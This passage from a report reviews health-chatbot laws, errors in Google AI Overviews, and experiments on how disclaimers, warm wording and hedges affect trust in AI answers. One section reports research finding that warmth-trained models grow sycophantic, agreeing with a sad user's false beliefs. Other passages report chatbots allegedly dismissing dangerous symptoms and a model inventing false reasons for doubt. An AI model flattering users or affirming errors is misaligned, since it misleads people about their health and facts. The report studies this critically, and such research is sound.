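Private plaintiffs have moved faster. As ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care* (2026) explains, Winters accuses OpenAI of practising medicine without authorisation and of violating AB 489, California's new licensing law for health AI. The AB 489 claim has an obvious weakness, because his injury came almost six months before the law took effect. In October 2026 the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued over a schedule that ChatGPT allegedly designed for reducing her medication. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly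 Tied To ChatGPT* reports that they argue this amounted to practising medicine without a licence. Because that accusation is about what the system did, it would stand even if every message had begun with "I am not a doctor".

Pennsylvania has asked for a preliminary injunction against Character.AI under its existing Medical Practice Act, according to the law firm Dechert. A state may not need a new statute to act against a company whose chatbot gives a false licence number.

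Other states passed laws in 2026 that concentrate on mental health:

- Colorado's HB26-1195, signed on 3 June, had an effective date of 12 August. It prohibits AI therapy chatbots and limits how licensed therapists may use AI. The Colorado General Assembly's *HB26-1195* (2026) exempts tools such as journaling and guided meditation, but only if they neither diagnose nor treat mental disorders and clearly disclose that they are no substitute for clinical care.
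- Nebraska enacted LB 525 on 14 April. Hooper Lundy's *Nebraska and Maine Pass Laws Addressing Chatbots and Mental Health* reports that it requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI, and forbids them to present themselves as designed to provide professional mental health care.
- Maine enacted LD 2082, which reserves therapy for licensed professionals.

By November, *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) also listed Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont, along with Illinois and Nevada, which had acted in 2025. California is not among them. Governor Newsom vetoed its AI psychotherapy bill, SB 903 (The Professions Cloud, *California Vetoed Its AI Therapy Bill (SB 903)*, 2026). He signed AB 1979 and SB 503, which take effect on 1 January 2027, but these protect clinicians' independent judgment and address bias in clinical software.

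Colorado's exemption requires a disclosure, but a company can't make a therapy chatbot lawful just by adding one.

### Health answers above the search results

Laws on titles and personas do little about medical answers that use neither. Google's AI Overviews, for example, are summaries that appear above the ordinary search results without a person's name attached. BMJ's *Invisible prescribers* (2025) argues that they replace a variety of sources with what looks like one definitive response, and reports that such summaries cut visits to the underlying websites by 40–60%.

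*Alarm at false health advice on Google AI* (The Guardian, January 2026) described several Google AI summaries that experts considered harmful. One advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods, which experts called "really dangerous". Many people with the disease struggle to keep weight on and need the calories. Another wrongly listed the pap test, which screens for cervical cancer, as a test for vaginal cancer. The mental health charity Mind criticised summaries on psychosis and eating disorders, and the cancer charity Eve Appeal found that the same search produced different summaries drawn from different sources.

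Google disputed the findings. According to Slashdot's *Google AI Overviews Put People at Risk of Harm* (2026), Google said the vast majority of its Overviews were factual and about as accurate as featured snippets, the older boxes that quote a single website. It objected that many of the examples were "incomplete screenshots". Search Engine Journal reports that Google also said the Overviews link to reputable sources.

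The Guardian's reporters were looking for errors, so their examples can't show how often Overviews are wrong, and Google may be right about the average. The point about links is weaker if BMJ's figures are correct, since a link can correct a mistake only for people who open it. Featured snippets are also an odd standard for safety, because an Overview combines several sources into one text, while a snippet shows whose words it contains and lets a reader recognise a hospital or a supplement shop.

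Within days Google had removed some of the summaries, including one on liver tests. *Google ditches some AI health summaries after experts' alarm* (Gregory, 2026) reports that experts had found its information on these tests "dangerous" and "alarming". One of the searches was for the normal range of liver blood tests. Normal ranges differ between laboratories and can depend on age and sex, so a bare number can reassure someone who is ill. Storyboard18's *Google pulls AI Overviews from select medical searches after Guardian investigation* (2026) reports that Google told the newspaper it does not comment on individual removals and focuses on broad improvements.

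### Whether warnings change what readers do

A standing warning is the obvious alternative if laws can't cover a plain, confident paragraph, but there is little evidence that such warnings work. In October 2023, Greussing and colleagues randomly divided 508 German adults into two groups. One group saw a notice that a chatbot's data sources were unknown and that its answers might have quality problems. Both groups then read the chatbot's conversation with a user about nanoparticles in sunscreen and rated it.

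The notice had no significant effect on how much people trusted the chatbot or how credible they found its information. It made the chatbot seem slightly less objective, but the effect was smaller than the minimum the researchers had decided in advance to treat as meaningful. Prior attitudes towards chatbots mattered far more. In a check on whether participants had taken in the notice, 55% failed. Excluding them didn't change the result, so inattention can't fully explain it.

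This doesn't quite show that warnings fail. The information in the chat was correct, so readers were right to keep trusting it, and a warning that lowered their trust would have encouraged them to rely on it too little. The participants also made no decisions of their own. A better experiment would give people a mix of right and wrong medical answers, with and without a warning, and record which ones they acted on.

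Earlier experiments that Greussing and colleagues review had mixed results. In 2019, Spence and colleagues found that raising suspicions about a news-reading robot's accuracy made people less willing to act on its message. In 2025, Lermann Henestrosa and Kimmerle found that disclaimers had no consistent effect on how people judged AI-written texts. Research on false news suggests that specific warnings work better than general ones. A trusted brand can also outweigh a warning, as it did for some users of GOV.UK Chat.

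### Accuracy and accountability

There is a reasonable case for letting warnings disappear as models improve. Suppose checking an answer takes ten minutes. If one answer in four is wrong, a reader who checks everything finds an error about every 40 minutes. If one in a hundred is wrong, it takes nearly 17 hours, and most sensible people will stop checking long before then. A warning on all hundred answers doesn't help them find the wrong one. Models are improving. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that its GPT-5.5 Instant model had cut factual problems in health answers by 71%. Sharma and colleagues found that models that read medical images more accurately also tended to include fewer disclaimers (a correlation of −0.64), although this may only mean that newer models differ from older ones in both respects.

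Sharma and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that even a highly accurate model is no substitute for professional advice, so every medical answer should include a disclaimer that adapts to the seriousness of the case. Part of this is right. "I am not a licensed professional" describes the model's professional standing, so it stays true however accurate the model becomes. A doctor who is right 99 times in 100 is still accountable for the other case, because that patient can sue or complain to a board that can suspend the doctor. A model's high average accuracy doesn't give patients that recourse when it is wrong.

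A licensed professional is also responsible for finding out what the patient hasn't mentioned. ArentFox Schiff describes a 2026 Oxford study in which more than 1,200 people used chatbots to work through medical scenarios. Given the full details, the chatbots reached the correct diagnosis in 94% of cases. The participants, who often omitted symptoms, chose the right course of action less than half the time, no better than with a web search. So a model's accuracy on complete cases may be a poor measure of how well it serves a patient who doesn't know which details matter.

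But a disclaimer only warns the patient that accountability is missing, and it may help the company more than the patient. After the parents of a student who died of an overdose sued OpenAI, the company told CBS News that ChatGPT is "not a substitute for medical or mental health care". Winters is asking the court for built-in refusals to diagnose or recommend treatment, which would go further than a disclaimer. Those refusals would have a drawback too. He went looking for answers online because, by his own account, several doctors had dismissed his symptoms, and a chatbot that refused would have left him still without answers.

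A specific warning would have helped Winters more than either. Hours before his emergency, he mentioned tenderness in his groin, and ChatGPT allegedly told him it was "not something dangerous". Adding "I am not a doctor" to that reply would have changed little. A reply explaining that such pain after weeks of sitting still can mean a blood clot and needs urgent care would have told him what to do. That warning would be worth reading however accurate the model usually was.

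It also depends on the system recognising the danger. In a Mount Sinai evaluation cited by ArentFox Schiff, ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, underrated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies. The researchers used scenarios written by doctors, tested the system at one point in time and made it choose a single urgency level, so it might do better in a real conversation. They told Fox News that in most of the emergencies it missed, the danger depended on how the patient's condition was changing over time.

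## Experiments on fluent and conversational answers

We can't tell from Scott Winters's lawsuit how much of his trust in ChatGPT came from how its answers sounded, because the same replies also gave him medical terms, a diagnosis and a plan. Experiments can better isolate the effect of wording by giving different people the same claim in different words. Researchers have suggested three reasons why polished, chatty answers win undeserved trust, each of which calls for a different remedy: the answers are easy to read, they seem to come from a person, or they give readers an answer when they would otherwise have to admit they don't know.

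### Ease of reading

Psychologists have long found that people tend to judge a statement as more likely to be true when it is easy to take in, for example because the print is clear or they have seen the statement before. They seem to treat this ease as evidence that the statement is true. Almost everything a language model generates is easy to read, so this tendency could make people more likely to believe its false statements as well as its true ones.

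The evidence for this effect in chatbots is mostly indirect. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Mayerhofer and colleagues in which people who mainly used a chatbot were more confident even when their accuracy was low. Several said the chatbot was more reliable than web search because its answers "sounded reasonable" or "made sense". That fits the theory, but an answer can also make sense because it is relevant and well organised. To isolate ease of reading, an experiment would need to cross smooth and clumsy wording with true and false content, while holding friendliness and length constant (length alone can raise trust). The true content matters as much as the false because, if smooth wording helps people believe true statements just as much, it isn't obvious that anyone should want clumsier answers.

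### Human-like cues and suspicion of machines

In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar propose that human-like wording makes readers less wary of a chatbot. They attribute this wariness to the "negative machine heuristic", a mental shortcut by which people assume that machines are mechanical, can't make subjective judgments and can't detect emotions. They suggest that this shortcut is less likely to come to mind when a chatbot converses naturally.

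In a preregistered experiment, researchers told 477 participants that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each participant sent it one question from a prepared list and received false information in either a more or a less conversational style. One of the false claims was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer, according to *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026). Participants who got the more conversational version found the information more credible, and the analysis traced this to a weaker negative machine heuristic.

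Liao and Sundar also varied whether people could check the answer. Some saw no checking tool, and some saw a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect. Others had a button for checking the claim, which was optional for one group and compulsory for another. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button. The icon alone was not enough, much like the notice that Greussing and colleagues showed to German readers. McVerry reports that nearly half of the participants who had the choice checked the claim. Those who chose to check may have been more doubtful to begin with, so the compulsory button is the better test of the effect of checking.

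Because every answer in this experiment was false, any extra trust was a mistake. The experiment therefore can't show whether a conversational style also helps people accept correct answers, which a developer would need to know before removing that style.

Yazan and colleagues gave 199 people six hard multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity after Brazil. A chatbot answered three correctly and three incorrectly. It used a neutral style for roughly half of the participants. For the rest, it gave the same answers with emojis and emotional words, opening with "Amazing question!" and closing with an offer to explore the topic further. Participants could search the web or ask other chatbots, and a browser extension recorded which pages they opened.

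When the chatbot was wrong, people agreed with the warm version more often than the neutral one. The estimated effect was 0.72 on the log-odds scale (p = 0.030), enough to raise a 50% chance of accepting a wrong answer to about 67%. The estimate for correct answers was almost the same, at 0.66, which would raise a 50% chance to about 66%. That result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057), but the difference between the two estimates is far smaller than the uncertainty in either. Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth leads to overreliance, but the simplest reading is that it made people more agreeable in general. Warmth had no significant effect on people's overall accuracy, as one would expect if the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

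Whether participants checked the chatbot's answer depended much more on the person than on the answer itself. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened an ordinary web page for all six questions and 63 did so for none. Participants who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to check, while the chatbot's warmth made no clear difference. A larger contrast in warmth might have had a larger effect, since participants rated even the neutral chatbot at 4.78 out of 7 for warmth, compared with 5.66 for the warm one.

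Bernhard, Brendel and Lichtenberg (2025), in *Can you imagine?*, found that when a customer service agent seemed more human, people were more satisfied and false answers reduced their satisfaction less. They recommend that companies use human-like agents. This advice is sensible for a company that wants satisfied customers, but a customer who has received a false answer may be better off annoyed, since annoyance might prompt them to complain or check the answer.

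### A ready answer in place of "I don't know"

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied whether people still admit ignorance when AI advice is available. In five experiments with 3,132 participants, they asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated *Momo*. They chose details so minor that little online text was likely to mention them, and the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always answered incorrectly. Participants could always leave an answer blank or write "I don't know".

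In the first experiment, people in the AI group could ask the live model each question. In the next three, those who asked for advice saw one of the model's recorded wrong answers. In the last, the advice appeared without their asking. Some participants in the last three experiments had money at stake. They gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. The table shows the share of questions that people declined to answer.

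| Experiment | Money at stake | Declined without AI | Declined with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a (live model) | No | 36% | 6% |
| 1b (recorded answers) | No | 44% | 3% |
| 2 (confidence also measured) | No | 17% | 1% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% |
| 3 (payment reminder at every question) | No | 32% | 2% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% |
| 4 (advice shown automatically) | No | 35% | 1% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% |

In the third experiment, when no money was at stake, people without AI answered "I don't know" to 32 of every hundred questions, got 28 right and got 40 wrong. People with AI answered "I don't know" to two, got 11 right and got 87 wrong. So about 30 of the 47 extra errors replaced an "I don't know", and the other 17 replaced a right answer. Some people must have known or guessed the right answer and then dropped it for the model's. In the second experiment, people with no money at stake were also more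 confident with AI, rating their confidence at 76 out of 100, compared with 30 without it.

Having money at stake helped somewhat. In the third experiment, people with money at stake asked for advice on 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 for those without, and had a higher share of right answers (16% compared with 11%). Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that money would do less to restore "I don't know" answers when AI was available, but they found no such difference in any of the three experiments.

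They suggest that people require less certainty before answering when a fluent answer is available. Their confidence figures also fit a simpler explanation, that people kept the same standard and just believed the advice. Under the payment rule, answering pays on average for anyone with more than a 50% chance of being right. With AI and money at stake, participants put their confidence at about 74, so by their own estimate they were right to answer. Participants without AI put theirs at about 38 yet declined only 21% of the questions, so if anything they answered too readily for their level of confidence.

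It is harder to decide whether participants were unreasonable to believe the advice. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that because the advice was usually wrong, following it can't count as sensible delegation to a reliable tool. But participants didn't know that the questions had been chosen to defeat the model. Stronger models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, often answered all but the hardest of the six correctly, and people who use such models have some reason to trust a chatbot on film trivia. The experiments therefore show that people will follow AI advice without noticing that the AI is unreliable on the subject, but not that they are wrong to follow AI advice in general. If the model were usually right, fewer people saying "I don't know" could be an improvement, and the researchers name this as the main open question.

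These experiments also don't show that fluent wording was responsible. The AI groups could see a short, fluent answer, and the other groups saw nothing. The model was told to answer briefly, which left little room for small talk. A third group that received the same wrong answers from a stranger, or in broken English, would help separate the influence of AI from the influence of any answer at all. Marcoccia and colleagues point out that people usually give too little weight to advice, moving only about a third of the way towards an adviser's view. Much of that research is about numerical estimates, though, which people can average with their own, and they can't do that when the choice is between a green turtle and a brown one.

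### Answers that show their reasoning

Many recent models generate intermediate text, known as a chain of thought, before the final answer. The extra computation often makes the answer more accurate. Apps may show users some of that text, a summary of it or just a label such as "analysing".

In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, a conceptual paper with no experiment, Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue that displayed reasoning encourages people to defer to AI for bad reasons. On their account, it makes the system look like something that thinks, and so like something that could be trusted with a decision. People actually hand over the decision when they also believe that the system knows more than they do. Seeming human isn't presented as sufficient, since most people wouldn't ask a random person to calculate a drug dose. Chatbots benefit from both their apparently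 human understanding and an old belief that machines are precise and objective.

This would explain a puzzle in Liao and Sundar's result, since a belief that machines lack intuition is not obviously a reason to doubt a claim about ginger and chemotherapy. If conversation weakens the belief that machines lack human judgment but leaves intact the belief that they don't make mistakes, people credit the chatbot with both human judgment and machine accuracy.

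*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) tested visual explanations of an AI system's decisions, shown either alone or with a written explanation from a language model. Adding the written explanation increased both people's trust in the AI and their sense that they understood its decisions. Because the researchers measured people's sense of understanding but did not manipulate it, they could not establish that it caused the trust. People can also feel that they understand a decision when they don't. Lack and colleagues cite a study in which some participants, given medical explanations that conflicted with known facts, concluded that "the model must know something I don't".

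The displayed steps may also differ from the computation that produced the answer. Lack and colleagues therefore want developers to stop giving users reasons for a model's outputs, while still using chains of thought internally. Their proposal goes too far for many everyday questions. When GOV.UK Chat told a pensioner with £33,000 that there was no need to repay the winter fuel payment, a visible step reading "assuming no other income" would have exposed the problem. The pensioner could have checked that assumption against a bank statement, whether or not it matched how the model reached its answer. Displayed reasons are more dangerous when readers can't check them and take their presence as proof of competence. In dermatology experiments that Lack and colleagues review, explanations made lay people more likely to follow AI advice uncritically, while experienced doctors were better at resisting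 wrong advice.

### When warmth changes the content

Liao and Sundar, like Yazan and colleagues, kept the claims fixed and changed the style. Training a model to sound friendly may also change its claims. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, trained five models to be warmer and found that all of them made more mistakes.

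The researchers started with 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT. They had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's 3,667 replies with more empathy, informality and reassurance, and told it to keep the meaning and facts the same. They then trained GPT-4o and four smaller models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families on the rewritten replies. They tested each model before and after this training on medical questions, general trivia, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

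The warm models' error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on the medical questions, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.4 points. (The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which presumably describes the worse conditions.) The gap between the warm and original models widened to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and was 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief along with the question. In the paper's example, a user who is feeling down says they think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm one sympathises and agrees.

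Ibrahim and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. The warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from the smallest one on the knowledge test, so the training had not simply damaged them. Their answers were shorter, but this accounted for little of the difference. In the most telling test, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a "cold" style (direct, concise and emotionally neutral). The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. Instructing a model to be warm, without extra training, sometimes caused similar errors, but the effect was smaller and less consistent.

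The researchers suggest that the models pick up a human habit. People who want to be kind often soften hard truths or avoid contradicting someone, so in ordinary text warm language tends to appear alongside agreement. If that is right, warmth and accuracy needn't conflict, and training on examples of kind but honest disagreement might preserve both, though nobody has yet shown that it would. The models date from 2024, and large developers use more elaborate training, so the effect may be much larger or smaller in current chatbots.

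This is worse than misplaced trust in a fixed answer. Suppose the housing allowance claimant writes that she is frightened of losing her flat and thinks, wrongly, that the limit is 20 hours. A warm model is more likely to confirm her figure, and she will probably take its reply as independent, authoritative support for her own guess.

### The Epistemia argument

*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, which sets out the idea of epistemia, argues that even a correct answer can do harm. (Two of its three authors also worked on the "I don't know" experiments.) A conventional search engine returns a list of documents for the reader to choose from, compare and judge. A chatbot searches, selects and explains, then gives the reader one finished text. The reader gets what the paper calls "the feeling of knowing without the labor of judgment". On this view, plausible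 wording replaces evaluation whether or not the answer is true, and the danger is that the systems succeed "precisely by making evaluation optional". The paper also argues that adding retrieval makes a system more convincing without making it more knowing.

The point about retrieval is overstated. The claimant needs the current limit, and a chatbot that fetches the Housing Office's current guide is more likely to give it than one that relies on its training.

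People also relied on information without evaluating it long before chatbots. Few passengers check a railway timetable's accuracy before going to the station, and they would gain little by doing so, because the railway has already checked it and will get complaints if it is wrong. The Epistemia argument is more persuasive as a complaint that nobody may have evaluated the answer than that the reader hasn't. In that form, it applies much more to an unchecked chatbot than to one whose operator tests its answers and publishes the results.

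Readers lose something when they accept a correct answer without its grounds, as with the flat reply about the housing allowance. But that reply lacked information, and making it less fluent would not have added any. The longer reply included more and was just as easy to read.

Clear prose also has measurable benefits. In studies that Yazan and colleagues review, people who searched by chatting did about as well as people who used a search engine, with fewer queries and less effort. Si and colleagues found in 2024 that people checked factual claims faster with ChatGPT's help than by reading Wikipedia passages, and about as accurately overall, but did worse when ChatGPT's explanation was wrong. The clarity that saved time made wrong explanations more convincing too. Clear prose may also let people who struggle with official language evaluate rules they otherwise couldn't follow.

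### Whether plainer wording would help

The cold models are the best argument for less human-like wording, because they became plainer with little or no loss of accuracy. Dropping the warmth training would probably reduce errors, which would help even readers who never check anything.

The case for a neutral tone is weaker when the content stays the same. If warmth raises agreement with right and wrong answers about equally, as it seemed to in Yazan and colleagues' experiment, a neutral tone lowers agreement with both. Suppose a chatbot is right 90 times in a hundred, and readers accept half of its answers, right or wrong, in a neutral tone and about two-thirds in a warm one. Over a hundred answers, switching to the neutral tone would stop readers from accepting about two wrong answers, but they would also reject about 15 more right ones. That could still be worthwhile if the wrong answers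 were about drug doses, but for most questions it would do more harm than good. Deliberately awkward prose would also make the answers harder for everyone to read.

A plain tone also wouldn't prevent the effect of being given a ready answer. The advice in the film experiments was already brief, and it still almost eliminated "I don't know" responses.

Rules about content can do more. For *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model. The researchers told the model to argue either for or against the theory, and it could change people's beliefs substantially in both directions. People whose model argued for the theory rated it as more informative, and reported more trust in AI, than people whose model argued against it. Telling the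 model to use only accurate information sharply reduced its ability to promote conspiracy theories. Earlier research suggests that language models persuade mainly by supplying a lot of relevant evidence, so a drier tone would probably have made less difference. But an instruction to be accurate can't help a model that lacks the right answer, as Step 3.5 Flash did with the turtle.

Human-like wording is also too broad a target. "Amazing question!" contains no information about the question or the answer, and a chatbot could drop it with almost no loss to the reader. "I don't know whether that applies to you", from the longer reply about the allowance, sounds just as human, but the claimant needs it. A rule against the word "I" would remove that sentence and keep the compliment.

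## Experiments on expressing doubt in words

A hedge such as "I don't know whether that applies to you" helps the claimant only if she notices it and then checks. Experiments suggest that hedges make many people more doubtful of an answer whether it is right or wrong, so the benefit depends heavily on which answers the system hedges.

### Hedges on medical answers

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, ran one of the first large experiments on expressing doubt in words. They asked 404 American adults eight yes-or-no medical questions that most lay people couldn't answer from memory. Participants could use any source, including the web. Most of them also saw answers from "AI system A", a fictional search engine. The answers were lightly edited replies from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, and the researchers chose the questions so that four answers were right and four were wrong.

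One group had no AI, and another saw the AI's answers without hedges. A third group saw first-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", and a fourth saw impersonal ones, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". In both hedging groups, hedges appeared on a randomly chosen half of the answers, so wrong answers were no more likely to be hedged than right ones.

When the system's answers contained no hedges, participants rated their confidence in them at 3.95 out of 5, agreed with them 81% of the time and got 64% of the questions right. With first-person hedges, confidence fell to 3.66 and agreement to 75%, while accuracy rose to 73%. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects in the same directions (3.80, 78% and 68%), none of them statistically significant. Participants with no AI got 74% right, but their higher score mainly reflects the study's design, because the system was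 wrong half the time and few people would benefit from using it.

Kim and colleagues also analysed right and wrong AI answers separately. The table shows how often participants' final answers matched the AI's. Ideally, they would match every right answer and no wrong ones.

| What participants saw | Matched right AI answers | Matched wrong AI answers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI (any match was a coincidence) | 78% | 35% |
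| AI without hedges | 89% | 67% |
| First-person group, answers without a hedge | 92% | 56% |
| First-person group, answers with a hedge | 89% | 48% |
| Impersonal group, answers without a hedge | 95% | 67% |
| Impersonal group, answers with a hedge | 83% | 52% |

Overreliance was a bigger problem than underreliance. People who saw no hedges agreed with two-thirds of the wrong answers and rejected about one in nine of the right ones. Adding a first-person hedge reduced agreement by 8 percentage points when the answer was wrong and by 3 when it was right. Impersonal hedges reduced it by 15 and 12 points, respectively. These figures are rough because the analysis was exploratory and each person saw only about two answers of each kind.

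Kim and colleagues conclude that first-person hedges work better, but the two hedging groups did not differ significantly in agreement or accuracy, which weakens the evidence for this. The table also suggests that impersonal hedges had more effect on how people treated the specific answers that contained them. The first-person group was warier of wrong answers even when those answers had no hedge, perhaps because a system that sometimes expresses uncertainty seems less reliable in general.

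A better argument for the first person is that it led more people to attribute the uncertainty to the AI. When the researchers asked why the system expressed uncertainty, 21% of the first-person group mentioned the AI's limitations, compared with 7% of the impersonal group. The impersonal group more often thought that the question was hard or the available information was poor (52% compared with 41%). "It's not clear whether you will lose your allowance" could therefore suggest that the rule is vague, when the rule is clear and the system lacks the claimant's work history. The first person also didn't make the system seem noticeably more human.

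### Why hedges have to be selective

Because the hedges were random, they gave participants no information about which answers were wrong. The hedges still helped because participants trusted an unreliable system too much, so almost anything that made them more suspicious would have helped.

With a more accurate system, random hedges would do harm. Suppose a system gives 900 right answers and 100 wrong ones, and hedges 200 of the 1,000 at random. About 180 of the hedged answers will be right and 20 wrong. If readers respond to first-person hedges as they did in this experiment, the hedges will stop them from accepting about two wrong answers but make them reject about five right ones.

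Suppose instead that the system hedges 80 of the wrong answers and 120 of the right ones. It still hedges 200 answers, but readers avoid about seven wrong answers and reject about four right ones. Although most of the hedged answers are still right, the hedges help because the system hedges 80% of its wrong answers and only 13% of its right ones. Readers can also put more trust in the other 800 answers, of which only 20 are wrong.

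More generally, let *w* be the share of hedged answers that are wrong. Based on the unrounded figures, a first-person hedge prevents 8.4*w* mistakes per hundred hedged answers and causes 3.0(1 − *w*). It reduces mistakes overall if *w* is above about 26%, compared with about 43% for an impersonal hedge. These thresholds would differ for other readers, and a developer might accept a lower one for drug doses, where believing a wrong answer is much worse than doubting a right one. Over time, readers would presumably learn to ignore random hedges and take selective ones more seriously.

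### What the model knows and what readers think it knows

To hedge selectively, a system needs some indication of which answers are likely to be wrong. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) found that the probabilities a language model computes often provide a useful indication, but readers can't see them. They tested GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 on multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability that each model assigned to each option. They tested a version of GPT-4o on short trivia questions, asked it whether its own answer was true, and recorded the probability it assigned to "true". Then they showed 301 people the models' answers, usually with explanations but never with the probabilities, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct.

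The researchers define two gaps between models and readers. The calibration gap is the difference between how well the model's internal confidence matches its accuracy and how well readers' confidence in its answers does. To measure each match, they sort answers into bands by confidence and compare the average confidence in each band with the share of answers that are correct. The models did much better than the readers, who generally thought the multiple-choice answers were more accurate than they were. (The researchers had deliberately included many questions that the models found hard, so readers of typical answers might be less overconfident.)

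The discrimination gap is the difference in how well models and readers can tell right answers from wrong ones. Given a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, GPT-3.5's internal confidence was higher for the right one about 75% of the time, but readers' confidence was higher for it only about 59% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. The results for PaLM 2 (75% and 60%) and GPT-4o (78% and 59%) were similar.

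In a second set of experiments, Steyvers and colleagues varied how sure the model sounded and how much it explained. Readers' confidence rose as the wording changed from "I am not sure" to "somewhat sure" to "sure". It also rose with the length of the explanation, although longer explanations did not help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. In a later experiment with 308 people, Kim and colleagues likewise found that explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers (*Fostering appropriate reliance on large language models*). So adding a long explanation to a hedged answer may undo some of the hedge's effect.

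A model can also invent reasons for doubt. In one physics question, two carts collide and stick together, and GPT-3.5 correctly answered that they then have the same velocity. When the researchers told it to sound unsure, it wrote that the carts might not be moving in the same direction, which is impossible if they are stuck together.

The researchers then estimated what would happen if the model's wording matched its internal confidence. They kept only the existing ratings in which the wording happened to fit, such as "I am not sure" on an answer with a low probability. Among these ratings, both gaps were narrower. That is roughly what one would expect if readers follow the wording and the model's confidence tracks its accuracy, but it does show that three simple phrases can convey much of the information in the model's probabilities. Training models to express that information is a separate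 problem. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models hold well-calibrated information about their accuracy even when nobody asks about confidence, but fail to express it in their answers.

Better-matched wording did not make people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. Participants in these experiments agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, using only their own knowledge, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Kim's participants could search the web, and said they had done so for 34% of answers with a first-person hedge, compared with 23% of those without. This is a reason to name the guide and the office in the longer reply about the housing allowance, as well as admit a gap.

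### How the same hedge changes meaning

Readers don't attach a fixed probability to a phrase like "I'm pretty sure". Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) studied this with a trivia game in *Rel-A.I.* Players saw a question, such as what the capital of Estonia is, and only the beginning of an AI agent's reply, such as "I'm certain it's...". They could use the agent's hidden answer or choose to look up the answer themselves later. They gained points for using a right answer, lost points for using a wrong one and scored nothing for looking it up. Players had little except the wording to judge by, so it probably mattered more than it would in an ordinary chat.

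In one experiment, 50 people played with two agents. One used confident phrases and moderate ones like "I'm pretty sure it's", and the other used moderate phrases and weak ones like "It could be". Players relied on 95% of the confident replies and 10% of the weak ones. They relied on moderate replies about five percentage points more often when these came from the agent that also used weak phrases. People seem to judge a phrase like "I'm pretty sure" against how certain the system usually sounds, so a developer who adds hedges to some answers may change how people read the others.

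In another experiment, players relied on weakly worded replies more often for college mathematics (15% of the time) than for law (7%). Zhou and colleagues suggest this is because people still think of computers as good at calculation. Greetings had a small effect; "I'm happy to help!" raised reliance by about three points.

Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) report in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* that people rely on plain statements like "The answer is...", which contain no expression of confidence, even more than on explicitly confident ones. The flat reply about the housing allowance may therefore have been more persuasive than one that began "I'm certain".

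### Hedges in Japanese and English

Rathi and colleagues also compared languages by asking three models to answer exam questions and include an expression of confidence. When GPT-4o answered in Japanese, 59% of these expressions were weak, such as the equivalent of "I think it's", compared with only about 4% in English. This follows ordinary usage, because Japanese speakers routinely say "I think" or "maybe" where English speakers would sound more definite.

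The researchers then recruited 45 bilingual people for each of three languages (French, German and Japanese) to play a version of the trivia game, half in English and half in the other language. The Japanese speakers relied on hedged answers more in Japanese than in English. The French and German speakers treated hedges much the same in both languages.

The same people played in both languages, so differences in personality or general trust in AI can't easily explain this. A simpler explanation is that hedges are less often reserved for doubtful statements in Japanese. If speakers soften most of their statements out of politeness or habit, a hedge gives readers little reason to suspect an error, and they can reasonably discount it. The same could happen in English if chatbots started to hedge everything.

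Rathi and colleagues also estimate how often a confidently worded answer misleads someone. They multiply the share of such answers that readers rely on by the share that are wrong. For GPT-4o this gives 66% × 11%, or about 7.5%, in English and 79% × 15%, or about 11.7%, in Japanese. These figures are rough, because they combine reliance measured on geography trivia with accuracy measured on exam questions. They also leave out hedged answers, which were the majority in Japanese, so they don't measure how often readers are misled overall. But a company that writes its hedges in English and translates them word for word could easily give its Japanese users a weaker warning than it intended.

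### Simulated readers

If the effect of a hedge depends on the language, the subject and the rest of the system's answers, developers need to test their wording often. Testing it on people every time a model or interface changes would be slow and expensive. Wang and Hu (2026) tested a cheaper method in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* They used language models as the players in the *Rel-A.I.* game and compared the models' choices with the published human results for five subjects and three levels of confidence.

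None of the seven models came close to matching how often people used the answers they were given. Phi-3.5 mini had the smallest average error, 20 percentage points, when the researchers gave it descriptions of different kinds of user to play. Without those descriptions, it used between 66% and 93% of the weakly worded answers, depending on the subject, whereas people had used between 6% and 15%. The smallest model always chose to look the answer up.

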